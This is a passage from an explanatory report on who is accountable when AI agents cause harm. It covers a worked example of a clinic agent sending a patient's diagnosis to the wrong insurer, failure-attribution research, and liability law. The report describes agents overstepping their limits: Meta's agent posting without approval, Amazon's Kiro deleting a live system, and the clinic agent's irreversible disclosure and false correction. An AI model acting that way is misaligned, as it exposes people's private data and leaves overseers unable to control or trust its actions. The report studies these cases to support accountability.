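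A later review also could not undo some effects. The weakness in the Medicare portal remained for about 12 weeks after the agent found it, and someone else could have used it during that time. OpenAI can ask a hosting company to delete an image, but it cannot delete a copy that somebody has already saved. If the clinic discovered its mistake after six months, the insurer might already have used Patient B's diagnosis to set a premium or refuse a claim.

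## Can the records show afterwards which step caused the harm?

Suppose Patient B complains six months later, and the clinic finds the message to the insurer in its log. An investigator must then establish what happened, which step caused it and on whose authority the agent acted. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses too much. They argue that most deployed systems keep too little evidence to answer such questions with confidence.

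A complete log of tool calls shows what happened. At the clinic, it would contain the search at step 6, the email at step 15 and the correction at step 30, each with its time and content. An entry that records a database call without the query or the result doesn't show which patient the agent looked up.

The same log lists the search before the email, but it doesn't show that the agent chose this diagnosis because of the match at step 6. As Nian and colleagues point out, a log records what each step did, not what the step relied on, so the investigator has to infer the connection. That is easy in the clinic case and much harder in a run of several hundred steps.

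The log also doesn't settle whether the disclosure was authorised. The agent stayed within the permissions a manager had given it, but nobody decided that this insurer should receive this diagnosis. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe the general problem that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that no authorisation decision covered.

### Changing one step and running the task again

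Researchers use the term failure attribution for the work of identifying which step and which component caused a bad outcome. Many of them define the cause with a counterfactual test, which asks what would have happened if one thing had been different. *ReCast* (2026) sets the test out clearly. The investigator keeps everything before a given step, replaces the action at that step with a correct one and runs the rest of the task again. If the task now succeeds, the step was a decisive error. If several steps pass the test, the earliest is the root cause:

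t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

To apply this at the clinic, the investigator first defines the failure as the insurer's receipt of Patient B's diagnosis. She then restores a copy of the clinic's systems as they stood before step 6, with outgoing email switched off so the test cannot repeat the disclosure. She makes the agent select the record whose date of birth matches the invoice and lets it continue. It looks up Patient A's diagnosis and tries to send that instead, so step 6 was a decisive error.

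Next she leaves the wrong match in place and changes step 15 so that the agent compares the dates of birth before writing to the insurer. This also prevents the disclosure, so step 15 is a decisive error too. Correcting step 30 makes no difference because the insurer already has the diagnosis. The rule about the earliest error selects step 6.

A different definition would select step 15. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the decisive step of a harmful run as the one that makes the goal unreachable. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* similarly looks for the moment when a trajectory becomes unrecoverable. The clinic could have corrected the match at any time up to step 14, but not after the email was sent. A vendor improving how its agent matches patients needs to know about step 6, while a clinic deciding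 where to put an approval gate needs to know about step 15.

The test is also inexact, because a language model can choose differently each time it runs. If the agent would have picked the right patient in half of all runs anyway, one re-run without the disclosure proves little. The investigator would have to run both versions many times and compare how often the disclosure occurs. She would also need the same model, which the developer may have replaced since.

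### How often do people and models find the right step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that later studies use. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions that required web searches, files and other tools.

Three experts divided the failures among themselves. They read the logs and visited the websites the agents had used, then named the agent mainly responsible for each failure, the step where it made the decisive error and the reason. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers, and they discussed these until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The annotation took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The step labelled correct is therefore the one the three experts agreed on, and nobody has confirmed it with a re-run.

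The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, search the logs for the error in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the responsible agent and was correct 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step worked best for identifying the decisive step but was correct only 14.2% of the time.

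These figures are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the right answer to the original question. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would name the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12%. The models were therefore much better than chance at finding the agent but hardly better at finding the step.

Guessing does so well partly because many of the logs have no more than ten steps. In the longer logs, which came from one carefully designed system and had up to 130 steps, the best of the three methods found the right step in 8.8% of cases. For the longest logs, accuracy was close to zero.

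*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that naming the agent that caused a failure is less precise than naming the step, because an agent usually acts many times in a run. The clinic used one agent for the whole task, so the investigator would learn nothing from having that agent named.

An approximate answer can still save time. For the longer logs, the model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the correct step 43% of the time. The methods were also more useful across many failures than for a single one. All three correctly identified which agent in the designed system made the most decisive errors. That could help a vendor choose which component to improve, but it wouldn't show what went wrong in Patient B's case.

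### Do later methods do better?

Reported scores are higher for newer methods, but the tests differ so much that it is hard to compare them. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which people marked the step that was the root cause. This step was typically 48 steps before the end of the run. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of the runs. A new method that reorganises the log before passing it to the model found the step in 24.1% and identified the responsible role in 51.1%.

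*AgentTrace* (2026), by contrast, reports accuracy between 90% and 100% in each of seven areas of work, including 95% in healthcare coordination. Its method traces the connections between steps, and the paper compares it with a language model that only reads the log. In 47% of its mistakes, that model chose the step where the fault became visible instead of the one where it began. An investigator at the clinic would make the same mistake if she blamed step 30 because a billing clerk had noticed the false correction. Differences in the difficulty of the test cases probably explain much of the gap between 24% and 95%.

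Naagarajan and Streif give another reason for caution. They compared attribution methods with a rule that always names the last step without reading the log, and the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of the failures in their own collection of airline and shop customer-service tasks, the agent gave up too early. No single action had ruined those tasks, so by convention the point where the agent stopped was labelled as the cause.

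When the researchers replayed the runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. On those 66, the last-step rule was little better than chance. Several published methods still clearly beat the rule in other tests, so the field has made real progress, but a method's high score means little until someone compares it with the rule's score. The figure was 11% partly because these agents often gave up. The clinic's agent instead took a harmful action, which makes its failure easier to trace than most of theirs.

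*Error Trace Regression*, a paper from ICML 2026, presents a method for finding the early error that leads a run to fail, such as a planning mistake at step 3 that corrupts the agent's memory for the next fifty steps. The method compares each step with a collection of healthy runs and gives it a higher anomaly score the less normal it looks. It then uses this score and the step's position to estimate the probability that the run will fail.

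The method found 81% of root-cause steps on ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, compared with 23% for an approach that used only the final outcome and 47% for one that used the probabilities the model had assigned to its own output. The 81% measures sensitivity, which does not count steps wrongly identified as root causes, so it cannot be compared with the 14.2% from Who&When.

The method depends on having healthy runs for comparison and on the harmful step looking different from the steps in them. At the clinic, step 6 looked like any other successful search. If earlier runs had contained similar mistakes that nobody noticed, those runs would have been counted as healthy, and the method would have classified such matches as normal.

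*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also compares failed runs with successful ones, but it flags every step whose score passes a threshold, so it can flag more than one contributing step. This fits the finding of Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, that a failed run often contains several errors, some of which the agent repairs, some of which do no harm, and only a few of which contribute to the outcome.

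### Harms without a single cause

Some harms have no single decisive step for any method to find. Suppose the clinic has a second agent, which sends insurers a monthly report. It has also confused the two patients, and on the same morning it sends Patient B's diagnosis to the same insurer. The investigator repeats her test:

| Change | Does the insurer receive the diagnosis? |
|---|---|
| Correct the billing agent only | Yes, from the reporting agent |
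| Correct the reporting agent only | Yes, from the billing agent |
| Correct both | No |

Both agents sent the diagnosis, so correcting only one agent's error does not prevent the disclosure. The test therefore finds no decisive error. Lawyers and philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because either cause would have been enough.

The test also fails when one agent causes a harm that another was about to cause. Suppose the billing agent's email reaches the insurer while the reporting agent's message is still in a queue, and the mail system then discards the queued message as a duplicate. If the investigator corrects the billing agent, the queued message goes through and the insurer receives the diagnosis anyway. Under the test, the billing agent is then not a cause, even though its email disclosed the diagnosis.

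A third difficulty arises when someone failed to prevent the harm. If the clinic required a clerk to check every outgoing diagnosis and the clerk never did, that failure contributed to the disclosure, but the agent's log does not record it. The investigator can add the missing check to her test only if she already knows that someone should have made it. Without a rule about who must check, there is no obvious limit to the list of people who could have prevented the disclosure, which includes the vendor's engineers and the insurer's staff.

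### Audita: verified evidence and degrees of responsibility

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that deals with all three cases. Every agent signs its messages with a digital key, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states what effect its command should have. The system seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. After an incident, it checks the signatures and links, and sets aside anything suspect or missing before it considers who was responsible.

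Audita then checks whether each command's effect reached the outcome. The queued message's effect did not, so the reporting agent is ruled out, while the billing agent remains a possible cause.

Each remaining participant receives a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing the participant's own action would change the outcome. If two agents both sent the diagnosis, k is 1 for each, because the other agent's message would have to be removed first. Each therefore gets a degree of 1/2, and with three agents each would get 1/3. In the original case, correcting either step 6 or step 15 alone prevents the disclosure, so both steps have a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to one, so they are not shares of the blame. Before reporting a cause, Audita removes it, reruns the incident and checks that the risk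 of the outcome falls.

Audita also separates causing harm from being at fault. A participant is culpable only if it broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance and the breach affected the outcome. If the breach had no effect, Audita reports that the participant neglected a duty but did not change the outcome. It also treats the absence of a required action as a possible cause, so the analysis could include a clerk's failure to make a check.

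Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems, with faults the researchers had introduced. They measured how far each method's reported degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones. The version of Audita meant for practical use, which never sees the right answers, had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.589 for a language model reading the log. In 138 of 145 harmful incidents, a method that names only one culprit would have missed another, because one model made a mistake and a second, which had a duty to combine the answers properly, let it through.

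The researchers also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated factory incidents modelled on 42 records of real robot accidents. Audita made no errors on its main test cases. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, it blamed no one, whereas language models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed the answer "none". When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, they framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts, but the same forgeries had no effect on the signed record.

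An error of zero shows only that Audita applies its theory of responsibility correctly, because the correct answers rest on the same theory. It does not show that a court or a patient would accept that theory. The verdict also depends on the duties registered beforehand, so whoever writes them has a large influence on it. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the clinic example, the agent was at fault at step 6 if the rules required it to match both name and date of birth, but if they required only a name, it caused the disclosure without breaking a rule.

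Audita cannot reliably find the cause of a failure from an ordinary log alone. On the runs in Who&When, which cannot be repeated, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, less often than language models that only read the logs (41.3% to 51.1%). It found the right step in 32.1% of cases, compared with 33.7% for the best language-model method. Both step figures are well above the 14.2% that Zhang and colleagues had reported, which suggests that the choice of model and set-up matters a great deal.

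Even where Audita is in place from the start, its guarantees depend on three assumptions: the agents run on software that can repeat a run exactly, nobody steals a signing key, and the agents influence each other only through recorded messages. With a commercial model that varies from run to run, Audita can offer only statistical support. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita could no longer trace part of the responsibility, though this didn't lead it to blame anyone wrongly. All the tests were simulations, and the computing work doubles with each additional suspect.

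### Tracing an action back to the person who started it

An investigator who has found the harmful step still has to find out who initiated it. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B. Agent B uses another company's add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run, so the investigator can't tell why B acted.

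The paper proposes two measures for this problem. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which someone can recover the full chain of responsibility from the record, for example from a user through an agent and a tool to an outside service. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links someone can recover per action. If a chain has five links and the record shows only the agent that acted and the tool it used, the depth for that action is two.

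Both measures can hide the most important case. If 39 of the clinic's 40 steps could be fully recovered from the log, completeness would be 97.5%, but the missing step could be the email to the insurer. A low average depth may only mean that most tasks were simple. A deployer would learn more by measuring completeness separately for irreversible actions.

A gap in the log can also make it impossible to tell whether anyone broke a rule. Suppose the clinic requires a clerk to approve each diagnosis before it is sent out, but its log has no field for approvals. An investigator then cannot tell whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. Even if the log has an approval field, an empty one is ambiguous, because either nobody approved the message or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each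 phase, such as a review, but consider the problem unsolved. In experiments, they recovered some information about responsibility after ordinary logs had gone missing, but this cannot replace evidence that was never captured.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses categories that separate an agent's poor choices from failures of authority and governance, and it lets a reviewer list contributing causes alongside the primary one. At the clinic, a reviewer might record the agent's wrong match as the primary cause and the lack of any check on outgoing diagnoses as a contributing one.

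### Does good logging make checkpoints unnecessary?

There is a reasonable case for relying on logs, because they cover every step, while a person can review only a few. Logging also adds little delay. When Nian and colleagues had software check each action before it ran and store the result in a tamper-evident record, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a clerk needs minutes to read a patient record. Reading the log later may be enough for reversible mistakes.

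But even a perfect log cannot contain a human decision that nobody made. If a clerk had reviewed the message before step 15, the record could show what the clerk saw and decided. Without a review, the investigator can ask the manager whether he would have approved the message, but he will already know about the complaint when he answers. The log can prove that nobody approved this disclosure, so the clinic cannot claim otherwise. The only human decision behind the email is then the general permission the manager gave when he set up the agent. No technical record can settle whether that permission is enough to make him morally responsible.

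Logs also come too late to help when a disclosure can't be reversed, and searching them takes a lot of work when no one has complained. Research on attribution gives little reason to expect that software will soon take over the whole investigation. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor for failed runs should rank runs for review rather than replace the review, because most of its alarms are false when failures are rare. Du and Chen likewise intend Audita's findings to inform human and legal judgement.

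The better alternative to a checkpoint is software that uses the same information to block an action. A rule that the date of birth on the invoice must match the patient record would have stopped the email at step 15 without a clerk, at any hour. Such a rule covers only errors that the deployer has foreseen, but for those it may well be more reliable than a person.

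## Who is responsible when no person approved the action?

From a good investigation, Patient B can learn that the clinic's agent matched the wrong record at step 6 and emailed the diagnosis at step 15. Patient B may also want to know who was at fault, who will explain what happened and who will pay for any harm, and these may be different people or organizations.

### Cause, blame, answerability and payment

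People use the word "responsible" for at least four things, which can fall on different parties at the clinic.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Possible answer at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose act or omission led to the disclosure? | The agent, the manager who gave it access and the vendor that designed its matching |
| Blame | Who deserves criticism? | A vendor engineer who knew that the agent matched patients by name alone and told nobody |
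| Answerability | Who owes Patient B an explanation? | The clinic, which held the record and put the agent to work |
| Payment | Who bears the cost? | The company that insures the clinic against claims |

The agent helped cause the disclosure, but it cannot pay compensation. The insurance company may have to pay although it did nothing wrong, and the clinic owes an explanation even if none of its staff deserves criticism. So even if nobody is to blame for an agent's action, someone may still be responsible for explaining it and paying compensation.

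### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody is to blame comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He was writing about machines that learn, and his argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions in light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she controls it and is responsible for the results. If the machine doesn't work as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.
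3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while it works, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for that particular action.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

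The language model in the clinic's agent probably doesn't learn in this way, because developers usually fix a model's parameters before customers use it. But the agent's actions still depend on search results, saved notes and chance, so nobody at the clinic or the vendor could have predicted that it would confuse these two patients on that day. Matthias also anticipated detection lag, pointing out that an autonomous agent acts where its creator cannot observe it, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later.

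He considered having a human expert verify the machine's work and take responsibility for it, but rejected this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argued that if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. This argument is convincing for a remote village but not for the clinic, which already employs billing clerks. The agent would still save the clerks most of their work if one of them checked only the messages that contained a diagnosis.

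A larger weakness is that Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability as one thing. He concludes that the manufacturer can be neither blamed nor made to pay, but his argument about control and knowledge mainly supports the conclusion about blame. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the law of compensation already has a doctrine for activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care. Matthias himself accepts that when an accident is nobody's fault, society sometimes shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

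### The problem of many hands

Blame can also be hard to assign when people control every part of a process. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

At the clinic, the manager gave the agent access to patient records, a vendor engineer wrote its instructions, a technician connected the email account, and the model developer trained the model to finish tasks. Each could truthfully say that their contribution was small and that the disclosure came much later. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control, but here several people each had some. An agent can make this problem worse by replacing one clerk's work with a system that staff at three organisations helped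 to build.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that describing a failure more specifically often makes it easier to identify who is responsible. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the damage from a massive oil spill, but easier to find who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, the clinic may learn more by asking who decided that a matching name was enough than by asking who leaked the diagnosis. Thompson accepts that this approach has limits, because the harm an organisation does can be greater than all the individual faults put together.

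Thompson also objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because that either blames all its members equally or excuses them all. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, which he argues weakened its recommendations. The commission found that agencies had failed to share information but did not identify who had failed to do so, so anyone trying to reform the agencies could not tell which jobs to change.

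### People chose how the agent would work

Even if nobody chose the disclosure, people made the choices that allowed it. In *The accountability vacuum*, an article from a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that the word "autonomous" hides this. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a person's capacity to act on moral principles she has accepted for herself. An agent can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without having that capacity, so "the agent decided" is an incomplete explanation that leaves out the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

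Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has organised these choices into five layers in a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The table applies the layers to the clinic, based on their description in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*.

| Layer | Possible choice | Who made it |
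|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reward the model for completing tasks | Model developer |
| Training and alignment | Do little to train the model to ask when it is unsure | Model developer |
| Deployment | Match patients by name, allow access to email and require no approval | Vendor and clinic |
| User's instructions | Tell the agent to clear all unpaid invoices | Clinic manager |
| Care after deployment | Let the agent run without reading its log | Clinic and vendor |

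Being on this list does not make anyone liable. For each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. Part of judging the harm is asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. At the clinic there was one, because the agent could have checked the date of birth.

This reply is compatible with the first step of Matthias's argument but changes what people are responsible for. The manager chose to let an agent email diagnoses that nobody had checked, even though he didn't choose to send Patient B's diagnosis to the wrong insurer. Matthias accepts something similar in a footnote, where he writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the most important one for Patient B.

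Hilbert identifies four obstacles to enforcing responsibility in this way. Several companies may have contributed to one injury, outsiders can't easily get evidence from inside an AI system, later changes may alter how the system behaves, and a lawsuit can take years while the system continues to operate. These obstacles could stop Patient B from proving who was at fault, even if someone was. Hilbert suggests that when a foreseeable harm occurs, the law could presume the company was careless unless it shows otherwise.

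### Is it enough to foresee the kind of harm?

Matthias could reply that nobody can be to blame for an error they could not foresee. Thompson answers that an executive need not foresee which employee will neglect which procedure, because some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. People who run a clinic know that patients sometimes share a name, and sending medical information to the wrong recipient is a familiar mistake.

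A known error rate can help a manager decide whether the agent needs supervision. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical foresight, writing that knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors and does not help to assign responsibility. He is right that the manager can't use an error rate to predict which patient the agent will confuse with another. But if the agent handles 200 invoices a day and mismatches one in 1,000, the clinic can expect about six wrong matches in a 30-day month. A manager who knew this and still let the agent send diagnoses without a check would be risking his patients' privacy, and they could reasonably blame him for it.

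### An agent with reasonable permissions

These replies are easy to apply to the clinic because its precautions were so poor. Suppose instead that the agent can open only the records of patients with unpaid invoices and can email only insurers the clinic already deals with. The software blocks any match unless both the name and date of birth agree. The vendor has tested the agent on 10,000 old invoices without finding a wrong match. Then two patients share a name and date of birth, and the agent sends one patient's diagnosis to the other's insurer.

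People still chose the agent's goal and permissions, and those choices contributed to the disclosure, but a choice can lead to harm without being a bad choice. Perhaps the clinic should also have compared patient numbers. After an accident, though, an investigator can almost always think of one more precaution. If leaving it out were always a fault, a clinic would deserve blame for every mistake made by an agent it used or a clerk it employed.

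Foreseeing the kind of harm doesn't make anyone blameworthy here either. The clinic foresaw that the agent might confuse patients, so it required the date of birth. It knew that a small risk remained, but a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation well also knows that the patient might die, and we don't blame the surgeon if that happens.

Matthias is therefore right that sometimes nobody is to blame, but such cases are rarer than his argument suggests. Even in this one, the clinic has to explain what happened and may have to pay. The Blog of the APA (2025), drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, argues that when an outcome is truly unforeseeable, an organisation is responsible instead for how it responds, such as whether it puts things right quickly. If the clinic discovered the mistake in March and changed nothing, the manager would be to blame when it happened again in April.

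A human clerk could make the same innocent mistake, so AI did not create this gap in blame. But the clerk could explain her thinking and apologise. Susienka argues that someone facing a decision as serious as the denial of life-saving treatment deserves to have it made and communicated by a person who appreciates the stakes. On that view, compensation alone is not enough. The argument applies less to a misdirected email, which would have been an accident even if a clerk had sent it. It would apply much more if the insurer then let its own agent refuse Patient B's treatment because of the diagnosis.

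### The moral crumple zone

When blame is difficult to assign, it may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly blame someone who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

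One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and a misleading reading led the operators to shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters, and the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

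She describes a similar pattern after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the automatic system handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients who felt pain, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months looking into the cause. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. If so,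 a leak of private data that goes unnoticed for months may be less likely to lead to someone being blamed unfairly than a deleted database that makes the news the same day. Elish studied a few well-known cases and how the public saw them, so we can't tell from her work how common the pattern is.

Medsker and Virmani see a moral crumple zone in an incident at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was meant to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud computing costs. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

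Amazon's explanation has some merit, since granting overly broad permissions is the kind of human choice that Medsker and Virmani want people to answer for. But Amazon also required two people to approve such changes, and had never extended that rule to agents. Calling the outage a user error draws attention to the engineer's permissions and away from that omission.

People may also have to answer for a system's decisions in everyday work, not only after an accident. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an interview study of 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI to help make decisions. In some jobs, the system decided whether to approve a loan and the worker had to explain the result to the customer. Some workers had no way to record circumstances the system couldn't see, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.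 The study shows that such jobs exist, but 16 interviews chosen to show contrasting cases can't establish how common they are.

### Meta's incident of March 2026

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. According to Futurism, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer contained inaccurate information, and another employee acted on it, which gave engineers access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see.

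The exposure lasted almost two hours according to Futurism, and more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta classified it as "SEV1", the second-highest level on its internal scale, but said no user data had been mishandled.

A Meta spokesperson emphasised that the agent had only answered a question. A disclaimer labelled the answer as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. The spokesperson added that the exposure would have been avoided "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

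There is much truth in this. An engineer took the action that exposed the data, and could have tested the advice, asked a colleague or done nothing. An engineer who changed access to sensitive data on a stranger's word would deserve some criticism, and it is hard to see why trusting a bot would be better. This engineer also seems to have had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to act in an emergency with misleading instruments.

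However, Meta's account leaves out other people's choices. Posting the answer was an action, and the agent took it without approval. If the agent had waited, the engineer who prompted it might have noticed the mistake. Even a reader who knew that a bot had written the answer could have assumed that the colleague who used the bot had checked it. Somebody at Meta allowed the agent to post, and Meta's systems allowed one employee's mistake to expose the data. Changing either of these might also have prevented the incident.

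The employee who followed the advice therefore probably deserves some of the blame, and those who set up the agent and the access controls may too. Meta, as both developer and deployer, is responsible for the whole arrangement. The case differs from the clinic's because a person at Meta could have stopped the agent's mistake from causing harm, though that person apparently did not know the advice was wrong.

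### What a human checkpoint changes

An approval gate before step 15 would give one person at the clinic both the knowledge and the power that Matthias's first step requires. If a billing clerk at that gate saw two different dates of birth and approved the message anyway, she would be to blame for that disclosure, whereas the manager is to blame only for how he set up the agent. The greater benefit for Patient B is that the clerk could reject the message and prevent the disclosure.

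The clinic could also add a checkpoint without giving her the knowledge or power to stop a mistake. Suppose she receives 200 requests a day on top of her other work, each reading "Send email to insurer?" She can't see the invoice, and her manager complains whenever she delays a message. Her name appears on every approval, but she knows no more about Patient B than she did before. If the clinic then blames her for the disclosure, it makes her a moral crumple zone.

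Medsker and Virmani warn that many review steps mainly protect the organisation from liability. They set three requirements for genuine oversight: the reviewer must know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can reverse the action; she must have enough time to consider this; and the software must enforce her refusal. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest similarly criticises laws that require human oversight but assume that the overseer can provide it.

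Thompson also recommends appointing overseers in advance, so that if they neglect their duty "we will know whom to blame". But he wants them to have the independence and information to do the job. SmarterArticles reports that a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group led to two recommendations in 2026, to name a human accountable for every decision and to govern the whole system rather than just the agent. Naming someone is much easier than giving them real authority. A clinic could follow the first recommendation in an afternoon by adding the clerk's name to a form, without giving her any more control over the agent.

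Even a real checkpoint does not make the clerk responsible for everything. If her screen showed the agent's notes instead of the original invoice, she could compare them with the patient record, find no difference and approve the message without being at fault. Whoever decided what her screen showed would then be more responsible than she was.

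## What does the law require, and whom does it hold liable?

A court may order someone to pay Patient B even if nobody at the clinic deserves blame for the disclosure at step 15. Liability, meaning accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, depends on where the clinic is, what harm the patient suffered and what evidence survives.

### An AI agent cannot be a defendant

An AI agent is not a legal person, so Patient B cannot sue it. It is also not an agent in the legal sense, which means someone who acts on another's behalf. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law that treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't argue that its software acted on its own, as it might about an employee. Under a model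 law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can bind a company to a contract that no human has reviewed.

The best-known ruling on this point concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A linked page on the same website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund.

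In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied liability for information from its representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

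*Moffatt* is well known but has limited weight as a precedent, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and Air Canada barely argued the point. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas the clinic's agent sent an email that Patient B never saw. Still, if a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it is probably no less responsible for an email the software sends.

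California has put a similar rule into statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

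Defendants keep every other defence and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A vendor in California could not argue that the agent chose by itself to send the diagnosis, but it could argue that the clinic had switched off a check on dates of birth, or that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The argument about foreseeability is close to the one behind the responsibility gap, and courts will have to decide when it amounts to the forbidden defence that the agent acted by itself.

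The statute does not create a new right to compensation either. Under the existing rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. Patient B would still have to prove that lack of care.

### Which company pays?

Dickinson Wright names the model developer, the vendor, the deployer and the employee who started the agent as possible defendants. Under Assembly Bill 316, none of them can defend themselves by blaming the software, but they can still argue that another defendant is responsible.

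Suppose a California jury assigns 60% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the model developer. In injury cases, California generally lets the injured person collect all of a financial loss from any one of the defendants. For distress, each defendant owes only its own share. If the jury valued Patient B's distress at $10,000 and the vendor had gone out of business, the patient would lose the vendor's $3,000 share.

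*Moffatt* does not help with this problem, because Air Canada was the only defendant. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal did not consider whether an outside supplier should have shared the cost.

American courts have begun to consider claims against AI suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a company selling AI hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go forward. In these rulings, neither court decided whether the company was liable.

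### What an injured person has to prove

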